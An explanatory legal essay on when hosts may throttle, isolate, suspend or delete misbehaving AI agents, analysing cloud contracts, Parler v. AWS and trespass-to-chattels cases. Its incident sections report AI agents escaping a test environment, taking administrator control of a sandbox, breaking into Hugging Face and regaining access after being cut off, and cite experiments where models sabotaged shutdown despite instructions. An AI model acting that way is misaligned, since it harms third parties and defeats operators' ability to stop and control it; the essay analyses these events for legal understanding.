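# When a Host May Lawfully Throttle or Evict a Misbehaving AI Agent

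## What a host controls and what it can do to an agent

A hosting company, or host, rents computing power to customers, who run their software on its machines. Some of that software now consists of AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps and act on other systems with little supervision. If an agent attacks outsiders, overloads the service or breaks the host's rules, the host can slow it, cut it off, stop it or erase it, often within minutes and without asking a judge. The hosting contract, the law of property and civil wrongs, and statutes about online services determine whether the host may do this and what it owes if it stops the wrong thing.

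### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models left a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores and shares AI models and datasets. They worked from a third party's sandbox, an isolated environment for running code that a customer of the cloud platform Modal had set up on Modal's machines.

The agents controlled a sandbox on Modal's machines for roughly two days before they entered Hugging Face's production systems. They reached the open internet on 8 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. The record that Hugging Face recovered starts at 02:28 UTC on 9 July. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports that they ran their first command with full administrator rights on the sandbox at 04:01 that morning. They entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut their access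 on 13 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reprints Hugging Face's summary, which counts about 17,600 actions over those days. Of these, 4,914 took place on 9 and 10 July, according to the daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

No one understood the whole incident at the time. OpenAI saw an early sign on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged odd network activity. Responders traced it to a test of the same kind, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July OpenAI took offline a server that agents had compromised, and two days later it resumed its cyber tests. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company described an autonomous agent system, admitted that it did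 not know which model drove it, and said that it had reported the matter to law enforcement. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, after a new alert the day before, OpenAI staff connected the attack with their own tests, and the company told the public on 21 July.

Modal's part came out last. Hugging Face's timeline of 27 July mentioned a sandbox at an outside provider, and a day later Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, confirmed to reporters that the provider was Modal. He explained that a customer had published an interface that let anyone on the internet run code in the customer's sandbox (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Modal says that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way", that the intruder's code ran inside that one customer's container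 (the sealed-off space in which the customer's program ran), and that no other customer's work suffered. It adds that customers have to opt in to this kind of open access. Hugging Face amended its account on 29 July to agree (Forlini, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, 2026). A later correction attributed the program to an unknown third party.

Modal does not say in its statement when it learned of the intruder or who closed the opening. A lawyer would want to know both before judging what Modal could or should have done.

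Early accounts described a single agent. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. According to their report, as cited in *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), roughly 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages and 700 of them joined the attack. A host that finds one agent on its machines may therefore be seeing a small part of a much larger group.

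### Three kinds of misbehaving agent

The same traffic can leave a host's machines for quite different reasons, and the legal position changes with the reason.

A customer might tell an obedient agent to break into other people's systems, or to send so many requests that the service slows down for everyone else. The customer who would complain about a suspension then caused the trouble, and the host's main worry is whether it has read the facts correctly.

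A stray agent also belongs to the customer, but it does things the customer never wanted. From OpenAI's perspective, the July agents were strays, because OpenAI had set them a security test and they went looking for the solutions in someone else's systems. Most straying is probably more mundane. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, reviews experiments in which agents cross a line through a series of small steps, each sensible on its own. He also describes a documented case in which an agent deleted its own files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. The customer may be careless or just unlucky, and might be grateful for a quick halt or furious about one that ruins a week of legitimate work.

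An intruding agent runs on the host's machines without permission from the host or the customer. In Modal's case, the account holder had not sent the agents and, as far as anyone has shown, did not know about them. Any step Modal took against them would still have affected that customer's container.

"Without permission" still seems to fit, even though the customer had built a service that ran code for anyone who sent it, which could be read as an open invitation. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that the interface asked for no password, but it also says that the agent exploited the application to gain administrator control inside the container. An offer to run a visitor's code does not obviously include permission to take over the system that runs it. *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, traces the exposure to the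 customer's own configuration. Calling the customer "innocent" here means only that it did not intend the attack, not that it took proper precautions.

A host can rarely tell the three apart from network traffic alone. It sees an account, a container and a stream of connections. In July, OpenAI had full access to its own logs and still needed a week after the attack ended to work out that the agents were its own.

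### Where an agent can be stopped

An agent has several parts, often on machines that belong to different companies. The model produces text, including requests such as "send this message" or "run this command". A conventional program carries out those requests, using whatever passwords and connections it has. Perez bases his analysis on this split. He cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which certain models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. But a model's resistance has no effect until the program acts on it, and closing an account or cutting a connection stops the program whatever the model writes.

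Perez lists six sites at which someone can halt a running agent.

| Site | Who typically controls it | What a halt there leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| The model, as it generates new output | Model provider | The program may still carry out instructions it already has |
| The interfaces to tools and outside services | Whoever deployed the agent | The program may retry, switch tools or find another route |
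| The server on which the program runs | Whoever deployed the agent, or the host | The program can start again somewhere else |
| The servers on which the model runs | Model provider | The program keeps running, with requests to its tools already sent |
| The chips underneath | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use keep working, because export controls govern who acquires them and not how they operate |
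| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects on outside systems remain, and the loss of power may damage the logs |

A host like Modal controls the program's server and the network connection out of it, which gives the host partial control over the agent's tools. It can block the route to an outside service, but it cannot cancel a password that the agent holds for an account there. The model usually runs on another company's servers. A very large cloud company may control more, since it can rent one customer the machines for both the program and the model, in a building whose power it also controls. But some of these controls are too crude to be much use against one agent. For example, cutting the power to a rack of machines stops every customer's programs on it.

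Modal controlled less than the list suggests, because the models and the programs that drove them ran in OpenAI's test environment. Modal's machines hosted a container through which the agents ran commands and relayed traffic. If Modal had shut it down on the morning of 9 July, the agents would have lost that base but kept running. It is hard to say how much this would have slowed them, but they had other routes and could switch easily. For example, according to OpenAI, an agent working inside the Modal container downloaded a large private file from a user's Hugging Face account on 12 July. That same evening, an agent fetched the same file through a server inside OpenAI's own environment.

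Hugging Face shut agents out on 13 July, but agents in OpenAI's tests were still running on 19 July. That day, agents using a different internal model found material that the earlier ones had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access to an OpenAI system. Perez calls such leftovers the blind spot of any stop, because halting an agent at any site does not undo the messages it has sent, the orders it has placed or the records it has changed.

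OpenAI controlled nearly everything involved on its own side, yet the shutdown still took days. On 20 July its staff stopped the active tests, shut down six processes and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and disabled 311 software repositories through which the agents had been passing messages. By 23 July they reported that all work with that family of models had been shut down. On 25 July they ended all training and use of the main model involved, and on 29 July they found and stopped one more version from the same family. Perez notes that the message channel was also a place to intervene, one that his list of six sites leaves out. His list is therefore useful but incomplete, and a host typically controls one or two of the sites on it.

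### From throttling to deletion

A host can throttle, isolate, suspend or delete an agent on its machines. Throttling limits the agent's computing power, network traffic or rate of requests while it keeps running. Isolating the agent lets it run but cuts it off from other systems. Suspending it stops it but keeps its data and saved state, while deleting it stops it and erases both. "Evict" covers both suspension and deletion, since either one removes the agent from the host's machines.

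| Measure | What it stops | What it preserves | Can the host undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle | Speed and volume only | The running agent, its data and its connections | Yes, by lifting the limit, though lost time stays lost |
| Isolate | Effects on other systems | The running agent and its data | Yes, by restoring the connections, though tasks that depended on them may have failed |
| Suspend | All activity on the host's machines | Stored data, and working memory if the host saves a copy first | Mostly, if the saved state is complete |
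| Delete | All activity on the host's machines | Nothing, apart from backups and copies elsewhere | No, unless a backup exists |

Throttling affects the customer less than the host's other measures do, but it gives victims little protection against some kinds of harm. It works on an agent that overloads a service, because the harm comes from the volume of requests. The July intrusion, however, was slow by a computer's standards. Its 17,600 recorded actions averaged fewer than three a minute over the whole campaign, and a little over five a minute on 11 July, the busiest day. These rates are only a rough guide, since one action may involve many network requests, but a limit designed to catch overload could easily have let the whole intrusion through.

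Isolation would have come closer to what Hugging Face needed from a host. Blocking the container's outbound traffic would have ended its use as a relay without altering its contents. Modal recommends a milder form as a precaution, in which customers limit outbound connections to those the program needs. OpenAI used the strict form on 20 July, when it initially denied all outbound network access to the research workloads in that environment. Isolation also makes a legitimate program useless if it depends on the internet, even though the program keeps running.

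How much suspension differs from deletion depends on what the host saves. An agent in the middle of a task keeps part of its progress in working memory, which is lost when the machine stops unless someone has copied it. The agent may then restart with its files intact but no record of how far it had got, and it may repeat a payment or leave a database half changed. Perez compares this to chemical plants, where operators shut things down in a fixed order because an abrupt halt can cause the accident it was supposed to prevent. Few hosted programs are that dangerous to stop, but a host that suspends an agent without checking what it is doing may cause damage that restarting it cannot repair.

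Deletion destroys evidence, which is easy to overlook in an emergency. Hugging Face reconstructed the campaign from logs that the agents had left on the outside sandbox. If someone had wiped that sandbox on 10 July, much of what the public knows about the incident would probably have been lost, including details that helped to establish what the agents had taken. OpenAI preserved the storage when it took its compromised server offline on 5 July, and it later put the model itself in restricted storage instead of erasing it. Both steps were therefore suspensions in the sense used here.

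The host also chooses whether to apply a measure to one process, one container or everything under the account. The choice may hardly matter to a customer with a single experimental program, but for a customer that runs a whole business from the account, it can matter more than the choice between isolating and suspending.

### Acting without a court

Self-help means enforcing one's rights without first asking a court for an order. Suppose a garage owner finds a stranger's car blocking the entrance and pushes it aside. Moving another person's property without consent is ordinarily a civil wrong. If the law accepts that the owner was entitled to clear the entrance, and that pushing the car was a reasonable way to do it, the owner has a privilege, a legal justification that makes an otherwise wrongful act lawful.

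A host must act without advance confirmation that a privilege covers what it does. If the other side sues, the host must prove the facts that justify its action. Some privileges protect a person who made a reasonable mistake about those facts, while others leave that person liable. Self-help is therefore risky, especially since a host usually acts when it knows least about the facts.

Whether a host may lawfully stop an agent depends partly on its contract with the customer. If the contract says that the host may suspend an account during an attack, a host that stays within that clause has the customer's consent and needs no privilege against the customer. Without such a clause, stopping a paying customer's program looks like a breach of contract. Erasing the customer's files may also be a wrong against property, though courts have disagreed about how far data counts as property. A host that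 has the right to stop an agent may still have no duty to do so.

Parties other than the host also use self-help. Hugging Face retrieved the agents' logs from a sandbox that was not its own, during what it calls its "counter-intervention" (in the summary that Schneier reprints). It would need a privilege of its own for this unless Modal or the customer agreed.

The agent itself cannot be a party to any of these disputes because it is not a legal person. It cannot own property, make a contract or bring a lawsuit. Companies can do all three because the law gives them legal personhood, which the United States, England and the European Union have not given to AI agents. A court would treat deleting an agent as deleting software and data, and would ask whose they were.

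Under present law, the relevant rights therefore belong to the people and companies around the agent. The customer has rights under the contract and in its data, the host has rights in its machines, and third parties have a right not to be attacked from those machines. If the agent is obedient, the customer's own conduct weakens its complaint. The customer has a stronger complaint if the agent is stray, particularly if a gentler measure would have worked. An intruding agent involves another party, the company that operates it. If Modal had erased everything in the container, OpenAI could in theory have objected to losing whatever its agents had stored there, though it is hard to imagine a court having much sympathy. The customer would also have lost its own program and data, after doing nothing worse than leaving access open.

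## The view that the contract decides

Every hosting account comes with terms that set out when the host may cut the customer off. On one view, those terms settle almost every question about a misbehaving agent. The host and the customer agreed in advance who may stop what, so the host does not need old legal doctrines on trespassing cattle and chimney smoke.

A contract can also settle questions that general law leaves vague, such as whether the host may act on suspicion alone and how many hours' warning the customer gets. Staff can follow it at any hour. A customer whose business could not survive a sudden stop can negotiate a longer warning, keep a copy of its system with a second host or go elsewhere. Other customers benefit too, because they share the machines and the host need not wait for a court order while someone else's agent slows them down. Most hosting customers are businesses,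 and American and English courts are reluctant to rewrite a bargain between businesses.

Many customers never bargained over their contracts, which weakens this view. The customer agreement of Amazon's cloud division, AWS (2026), lets the company change the terms at any time by posting a new version, which binds customers who keep using the service. The agreement also excludes any extra term that a customer tries to add. A large bank can insist on a separately negotiated contract, but a two-person start-up must accept the standard form or go elsewhere. Courts routinely enforce standard forms, so the lack of bargaining does not defeat the view, but it helps explain why the law keeps some control over how hosts use these forms.

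### Suspension and termination for breach

When a host suspends a service under a contract, its obligations pause but the contract remains in force. Termination for breach ends the contract, including the host's duty to run the customer's programs or store the customer's data.

A host can reverse a suspension, so it can reasonably ask for the right to suspend on incomplete evidence. Termination takes away more, so contracts usually reserve it for a serious breach that the customer has failed to fix. A host that sees an attack coming from a container may therefore have the right to stop the container at once but have to wait another month before it can close the account.

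Without a suspension clause, an English host might have the right to expel a customer for good but no clear right to stop the customer's agent for an hour. English law allows one side to end a contract after a sufficiently serious breach by the other, but judges have not recognised a general right to stop performing while keeping the contract in force. By contrast, under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, a material breach first allows the other side to withhold its own performance, and it ends the contract only if the breach goes uncured.

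"Suspension" in these contracts can also mean more than stopping a program. AWS may suspend a customer's right to use "any portion or all" of its services, which seems broad enough to cover isolating a container by cutting its network connection. It presumably covers throttling too, since it would be odd if a host could withdraw a service altogether but not slow it down.

### The clauses of the large hosts

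The table compares the June 2026 AWS agreement with Google Cloud's terms as of mid-2025 and marks one later change.

| | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Main triggers for suspension | Security risk to the service or any third party; possible harm to AWS's systems or other customers; possible liability or fraud; material breach | Breach of the acceptable use policy or the usage restrictions; need to protect the service or other customers; suspected unauthorised access; legal requirement |
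| Standard of belief | AWS must "reasonably determine" that a trigger exists | Awareness of a policy violation; reasonable belief that protection is necessary; mere suspicion of unauthorised access |
| Notice | Suspension takes effect immediately upon notice | A request to correct a policy violation; for immediate suspensions, reasons afterwards if the customer asks |
| Time to cure before suspension | None | 24 hours for a policy violation, otherwise none |
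| Scope | Any part of the services, or all | Any part of the services, or all |
| Termination for breach | After 30 days without a cure; at once if the problem that justified suspension has no remedy | After 30 days without a cure; since September 2026, also at once if Google reasonably determines that the customer's breach has no cure |
| Data after termination | Kept for 30 days, except when AWS terminates for cause | Access ends with the contract |

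AWS's and Google's terms differ most on attacks against outsiders. AWS can act at once against a security risk to "any third party", which would cover an agent attacking a company like Hugging Face from an AWS machine. Google's right to suspend immediately for protection covers its own service, its infrastructure and its other customers. For an attack aimed only at an outsider, Google would more naturally rely on its rule for policy violations, under which it asks the customer to fix the problem and may suspend if the customer has not done so within 24 hours.

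An agent can do a lot in twenty-four hours. The July intruders spent about two days on the sandbox before they entered Hugging Face's production systems, so a host with Google's terms could have spotted them immediately, waited a full day, and still stopped them in time. But if it had first noticed them on the day of the break-in, the grace period could have covered most of the busiest day of the attack.

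Google may not have to wait 24 hours. It can suspend immediately if a customer breaches the contract's "Restrictions" section, which forbids using the service in violation of the acceptable use policy. Read literally, that lets Google skip the grace period for every policy violation, so the grace period would have no effect. A court would probably look for a reading that gives both clauses some effect, and might resolve the doubt against Google because Google wrote them. In its help pages, Google takes a middle position and warns that it might suspend a project without notice if a violation creates an emergency security issue.

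Neither host promises that the customer will see the notice. Both treat an email as received when they send it, and AWS may instead post a notice on its website. A customer whose agent runs overnight may not see the notice until after the agent has stopped.

Both contracts leave the scope of a suspension to the host. Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines* state that the company can suspend a project (a group of related resources), a user's account or a billing account, and that suspending a billing account stops every resource attached to it. A customer could limit its losses by giving an experimental agent its own project and billing account. Older Google contracts gave the host less discretion. A clause in Law Insider's *Emergency Security Issues Sample Clauses* confined an emergency suspension to the minimum extent and duration necessary. Microsoft has long promised in its Azure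 terms to suspend only to the extent reasonably necessary. Smaller providers draw on the same standard clauses. LabStats, a software service, has an emergency clause with the same title as Google's, which covers violations that could disrupt its service, its servers or other customers.

Google promises to lift an immediate suspension once the cause no longer exists. AWS makes no such promise in its suspension clause, and does not commit there to preserving the customer's data during a suspension. Google marks a suspended project for deletion after nine months and deletes it about 30 days later, though it deletes some stored files much sooner after marking the project.

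None of these suspension clauses gives the host an express right to erase a running program immediately. AWS's termination terms come closest. AWS normally promises not to remove a customer's content for 30 days after the contract ends, but that promise does not apply if AWS terminates for cause. A host that wants to delete an agent under its contract would therefore be safer ending the contract first.

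### Clauses written for agents

Hosts have started to mention AI agents explicitly in their terms. Google Cloud's change log shows that it added terms for "Agentic AI Services" in April 2025 and defined them in early 2026. In October 2026 Google extended its usage restrictions to "AI Agents", according to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*, a machine-written summary by a service that tracks changes in online contracts. Among other restrictions, customers may not use AI agents for high-risk activities, for unapproved cryptocurrency mining or in violation of the acceptable use policy. If an agent breaks these rules and a third party sues Google, the customer must cover the cost.

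The new wording probably changes less than it appears to. The definition of "AI Agent" comes from the terms for particular Google services, so it may not cover an agent that a customer built elsewhere and runs on an ordinary rented machine. But that agent still uses Google's service, and the general restrictions already apply to it. The new wording may mainly stop customers from arguing that the agent broke the rules and they did not.

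AWS's agreement rules out the same argument without mentioning AI. It makes customers responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it, unless AWS caused it by breaching the agreement. This covers an agent's actions as well as a careless employee's.

Google's October changes restrict what agents may do but do not cover how Google should stop an agent, such as whether to first save its working memory or let it finish a payment.

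### Parler v. Amazon Web Services

The best-known test of a cloud suspension clause involved posts by human users. Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, had used AWS since June 2018 under a contract that incorporated AWS's acceptable use policy. Judge Barbara Rothstein described the dispute in her order of 21 January 2021, *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services, Inc.*, available on FindLaw.

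Parler moderated its users' posts as little as it could. AWS claimed to have complained repeatedly about violent content in the preceding weeks without getting an adequate response. Parler replied that AWS knew Parler was working on the problem and had seemed keen to do more business with it. Many new users joined Parler after supporters of Donald Trump attacked the US Capitol on 6 January and Twitter and Facebook banned him two days later. Parler acknowledged a backlog of 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence.

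On 9 January AWS emailed Parler that it would suspend the account at 11:59 the next night, saying that Parler could not comply with the terms and posed a risk to public safety. Parler went offline overnight and sued the next morning. *Parler sues Amazon over removal from servers after Capitol riot* (Dolmetsch and Day, 2021) reports that Parler asked the federal court in Seattle to make AWS maintain the account, and compared the shutdown to taking a patient off life support. Amazon called the suspension a "last resort" in court filings, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Dead end for Parler*.

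Parler claimed that AWS had conspired with Twitter to restrain competition, broken its contract with Parler, and wrongly interfered with Parler's business. The contract claim relied on a clause that allowed either side to terminate for a material breach only if the breach remained uncured 30 days after notice. Parler said that AWS first told it of such a breach hours before the shutdown.

Rothstein found that Parler had overlooked the next clause. That clause allowed AWS to terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend, and another let it suspend immediately if Parler was in breach. Parler did not deny that some of its users' posts violated the policy. AWS insisted that it had only suspended the account, not terminated it, but the judge saw no need to decide which it had done, because the contract allowed either step in the same circumstances.

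Parler wanted a preliminary injunction, a court order that would restore its service until a full trial. To get one, it ordinarily had to show that it would probably win, that it would otherwise probably suffer harm that money could not repair, and that both fairness and the public interest favoured the order. Rothstein found that Parler had not shown it would probably win, and said the question was "not a close call". She accepted that being driven out of business might be irreparable, but Parler had conceded that damages could compensate for much of the harm. She also rejected any suggestion that the public interest required AWS to host incendiary speech after the riot. She denied the injunction but did not dismiss Parler's claims.

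Parler came back online in mid-February with another host, SkySilk, according to MyNorthwest's *Parler drops Amazon lawsuit, then files new one in King County court* (2021). On 2 March it dropped the federal case and sued for damages in a Washington state court. Parler repeated its 30-day argument, and Engadget's *Parler sues Amazon again, this time in Washington state* quotes the complaint as calling sudden termination "unbelievably damaging". Data Center Dynamics' *Parler drops one lawsuit against AWS, immediately files another* reports that Parler added claims of defamation, bad faith and a breach of the state's consumer protection law. Amazon moved the case to federal court, but Rothstein sent it back, according to The Chronicle's *Parler's dispute with Amazon headed back to King County Superior Court*. There appears to be no public ruling on the bad-faith claim.

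The January order supports the contract view, but the judge was predicting the outcome from written evidence gathered in a few days, and AWS had an easy case because Parler admitted the breach. A customer whose agent is accused of an attack may well deny that the attack happened or that the agent belonged to it. The order offers little guidance on what happens when a host misreads its evidence.

AWS has also changed its terms since 2021, when any breach that justified suspension also justified immediate termination. Under the 2026 agreement, the breach must be material, and AWS can terminate immediately only if the breach can't be remedied or hasn't been remedied within 30 days of the suspension. The distinction between suspension and termination, which Rothstein set aside, could therefore now decide a case. AWS could still suspend a customer like Parler overnight, but terminating the account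 would be harder, because Parler was already developing a better moderation system and could have argued that its breach could be remedied.

Google has moved in the opposite direction. Until September 2026, it had to give a customer 30 days to fix a material breach before terminating for it. It can now terminate immediately if it reasonably determines that the breach is incurable, according to ConductAtlas's (2026) comparison of the two texts. The two hosts now have similar rules, which depend heavily on which breaches count as curable.

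### Good faith and honest mistakes

The words "reasonably determine" help both sides. A customer can argue that the evidence did not justify a suspension, and does not need to prove that AWS acted in bad faith. But AWS has to show only that its conclusion was reasonable at the time, even if the agent later turns out to have been harmless. This protection for reasonable mistakes is one of the contract's main advantages over self-help, where such a mistake is not always a defence.

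Even without such words, the law limits how one party may use a discretion that affects the other. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), a ship's engineer had disappeared at sea, and his contract denied his widow a death benefit if, in the company's opinion, his own wilful act had caused his death. BP decided that he had killed himself. The UK Supreme Court held that a company making such a decision must consider relevant matters and ignore irrelevant ones, and that BP had lacked good enough evidence for a finding of suicide. A host might face the same criticism if it shut down a business because of an automated alarm without checking logs that contradicted it. If an attack were under way, a court would presumably ask only what the host could have checked in the few minutes it had. English courts have generally declined to apply *Braganza* to a plain right to end a contract, so it is more useful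 for challenging a finding of wrongdoing than for challenging 30 days' notice without reasons.

American law implies a duty of good faith into every contract, but states differ over how much the duty adds to a clear clause. Washington's Supreme Court held in *Rekhter v. Department of Social and Health Services* (2014) that the duty applies when a contract gives one party discretion to determine a term. California's Supreme Court, in *Carma Developers v. Marathon Development* (1992), refused to use the duty to prohibit what a contract expressly permits. California law governs Google's standard contract for most customers.

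The difference matters most for the scope of a suspension. Suppose one container is attacking outsiders and the host shuts down the customer's whole account, including an unrelated online shop. The host would point to its right to suspend "all" services. The customer would reply that choosing whether to suspend some services or all of them is a discretion, and that nobody acting in good faith would close the shop when isolating the container would have ended the attack. This argument would probably be stronger in Washington or England than in California. It would be stronger still if the host had ample time to choose.

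### Unfair terms and consumers

Courts can refuse to enforce a clause that is unfair enough, but a suspension clause is hard to challenge on that ground. American courts usually require both an unfair bargaining process and a harsh result before they call a term unconscionable, and business customers rarely succeed with this argument. A power to stop ongoing attacks is hard to describe as harsh. A clause that let the host erase everything on suspicion alone would be easier to challenge.

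English law gives small businesses a little more protection. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a company that uses its own standard terms cannot rely on one of them to provide no service, or a substantially different one, unless that term is reasonable. This rule does not apply if the contract is under English law only because the parties chose it, and the Act also exempts some international supply contracts. Many cloud customers may therefore not be covered.

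Consumers have stronger protection. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, a term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. The EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms lists as potentially unfair a term that lets a business end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice, unless there are serious grounds. Someone who runs a personal agent on a rented server could well be a consumer. The host would presumably have serious grounds if the agent were attacking hospitals, but probably not if it had slightly exceeded a usage limit. Separate EU rules require some hosts to give notice and reasons regardless of the contract.

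Australia's unfair-terms law protects small businesses as well as consumers, so it offers some evidence of how such laws affect cloud contracts. According to its change log, Google revised five clauses in November 2023 because of that law, none of them in the section on suspension. AWS gives Australian consumers and small businesses 30 days' notice of seriously adverse changes to the agreement and narrows their duty to cover its losses, but does not change its suspension clause for them. Lawyers at both companies apparently concluded that they could keep a broad right to suspend, even though the law led them to rewrite other terms.

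### Obedient, stray and intruding agents

The contract view works well when the agent does what its customer ordered. A customer who orders an attack has broken the acceptable use policy of almost any host, and AWS can suspend the account as soon as it reasonably determines what is happening. AWS could plausibly also terminate the account immediately, though the customer might argue that it can remedy the breach by calling off the agent. AWS would answer that it has no reason to trust the customer again.

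Stray agents show why it is useful to separate suspension from termination. AWS can suspend for the security risk alone, without proving that the customer was careless. But the customer can often fix the problem by changing the agent's instructions or removing its passwords, and AWS would then have no right to close the account immediately. Google's 24-hour rule suits a stray agent that commits a minor violation, since the customer will often be glad to correct it. If the agent is copying private files, Google would want to use one of its grounds for immediate suspension.

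The wording is harder to apply to an intruding agent. AWS's security clause covers risks from use of the service by the customer or by an "End User", someone who uses the service through the customer, and an intruder is not obviously either. AWS would probably rely on a further clause that treats any action the customer permits or facilitates as the customer's own. That clause fits a customer who left an interface open to the internet, but it fits less well if the intruder stole a password that the customer had guarded carefully.

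Google avoids most of this difficulty because it can suspend immediately when it suspects unauthorised access by a third party, without accusing the customer of anything. Its acceptable use policy fits this situation less well. In a version from Google Cloud (2026), the customer agrees not to "allow" third parties to use the service to violate other people's rights, and a customer who did not know about the intruder could argue that it allowed nothing. In its guidance on abuse alerts, Google Cloud lists potentially compromised passwords and keys among the problems it looks for and adds that it tries not to disrupt customers' critical work, but this is not a contractual promise.

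### Where there is no contract

All these clauses bind the host and its customer. The company that operates an intruding agent has not agreed to them, so it has not consented to anything the host does to the agent or to the data the agent has stored. The customer cannot consent on the company's behalf.

A host might argue that the intruder accepted its terms by using the service, but the argument looks weak. The AWS agreement takes effect when a person clicks to accept it or uses any of the services, whichever comes first. On that reasoning, OpenAI would have been bound by a host's terms as soon as one of its agents ran a command on the host's machines. But an agent cannot make a contract, and nobody at OpenAI knew where its agents were. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a federal appeals court refused to bind a website visitor to terms that appeared only behind a link at the bottom of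 the page, because he had no adequate notice of them. An operator whose agent enters a stranger's container through someone else's interface has even less notice.

AWS's agreement creates almost no rights for outsiders, so a company under attack from an AWS machine could not sue under the suspension clause to make AWS use it. The clause also does not permit AWS to follow an agent onto a machine that belongs to neither AWS nor its customer.

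A host that suspends the customer's container will usually also stop the intruding agent. The customer has agreed to that step, and the intruder's operator has little ground to complain about losing access to a machine it had no right to use. The operator might object more seriously if the host erased the operator's data or copied its files. To answer that objection, the host would have to rely on its own rights in the machines.

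## The view that an owner may protect its machines

Property rights, unlike most contracts, bind strangers. A host can object to anyone who interferes with its machines, including a company whose agent entered through a customer's open interface. On the property view, the host may remove that agent even if no contract covers the situation.

The argument is most persuasive when there is no time to go to court. *How the Law Responds to Self-Help* (Lichtman, 2004) explains that the law tolerates some acts it would otherwise forbid because official remedies would be hopelessly inadequate. Lichtman calls self-defence the most familiar example, since the police cannot protect everyone from an imminent attack. A host whose machines are failing under an agent's requests is in a similar position. A judge might issue an emergency order within a day, but would want to know whom it should bind, and Hugging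 Face did not know whose agents it was fighting. Perez points out that no American statute settles who may halt an AI agent. Property law is general enough to fill part of that gap.

This view lets a host protect its own machines, but an agent may do all its damage elsewhere. The view is also harder to apply when the host has rented the machine to someone who wants the agent to keep running.

### The elements of trespass to chattels

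Trespass to chattels is the civil wrong of intentionally interfering with another's movable property. Computers count as movable property, even when mounted in a rack. *Trespass Torts and Self-Help for an Electronic Age* (Sharkey, 2009) quotes the definition in section 217 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American law on civil wrongs. Under that definition, a person can commit the wrong by dispossessing someone of a chattel or by "using or intermeddling with" a chattel in someone else's possession.

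Running a program on another company's computer is plainly a use of it. But under section 218, the possessor can sue over an unauthorised use only if it dispossesses them of the chattel, impairs the chattel's condition, quality or value, deprives them of its use for a substantial time, or harms them or some other person or thing in which they have a legally protected interest.

Section 218 protects whoever possesses the chattel, even if someone else owns it. So a small sandbox service that rents its machines from a larger cloud company could probably rely on it too.

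### From spam to auction robots

American courts began applying these rules to computers in the 1990s. *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a Supreme Court of California decision, reviews the main cases and distinguishes among them.

| Case | What the defendant did | Effect on the computers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thrifty-Tel v. Bezenek* (1996) | Ran a program that searched a phone company's system for access codes | Some subscribers could not get a line | Trespass |
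| *CompuServe v. Cyber Promotions* (1997) | Sent bulk email to an internet provider's subscribers | The email used up disk space and processing power | Injunction |
| *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000) | Sent about 100,000 automated requests a day to eBay's website | Between 1 and 2 percent of eBay's requests, with a risk of imitators | Preliminary injunction |
| *Ticketmaster v. Tickets.com* (2000) | Collected data from a website automatically | Very small, with no sign of imitators | Insufficient evidence of trespass |
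| *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) | Sent six mass emails in 21 months | None that Intel could show | No trespass |

The eBay case comes closest to a dispute over an AI agent. Bidder's Edge ran a site that gathered listings from several auction sites, and its robots made roughly 70 requests a minute to eBay. The judge worried that if he refused an injunction, other companies would send their own robots, and that together they could slow eBay's system or make it unavailable. He did not accept that either the robots' unauthorised presence or the small extra cost to eBay was enough for an injunction.

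Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, emailed thousands of Intel employees to criticise how the company treated its staff. Intel asked him to stop, but he sent another mailing. Its technicians tried to block his messages, but he evaded them by using different computers. Intel argued that he had taken up the working time of the employees who read the emails and the technicians who tried to block them.

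By four votes to three, the Supreme Court of California held that the messages had not injured Intel's computers, which had worked as intended. A trespass claim required actual or threatened damage to the system or its functioning. Briefly using a little of Intel's processing power was not enough. The court also refused to count the cost of blocking the messages, because otherwise any owner could create the injury required for a lawsuit by spending money on blocking. Justice Janice Rogers Brown argued in dissent that Intel had built the system to make its employees productive, and that up to 200,000 unwanted messages had made it less useful for that purpose.

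An agent that floods a host's network resembles the spam in *CompuServe*, so the host would have a good claim. The host would not have to wait for its service to collapse, since threatened harm is enough. The worry about imitators also seems more realistic for agents than it was for auction sites, because one operator can start a thousand copies of an agent in an afternoon.

The July intrusion would have been a harder case if the host had relied on load alone. Bidder's Edge made more than five times as many requests to eBay in a single day as Hugging Face counted actions in the whole campaign. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the agents put very little load on the host's machines. A host would have a stronger argument that the agents took administrator control of a container, whereas Hamidi had breached no security barrier. If an agent changes system software or locks the rightful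 users out, a court could reasonably find an impairment or even a dispossession, however little computing power the agent uses.

### A lower threshold for self-help

If an agent running on a host's system uses almost no computing power and harms nobody, the host would probably lose a trespass claim in California under *Hamidi*, but it would not have to let the agent stay.

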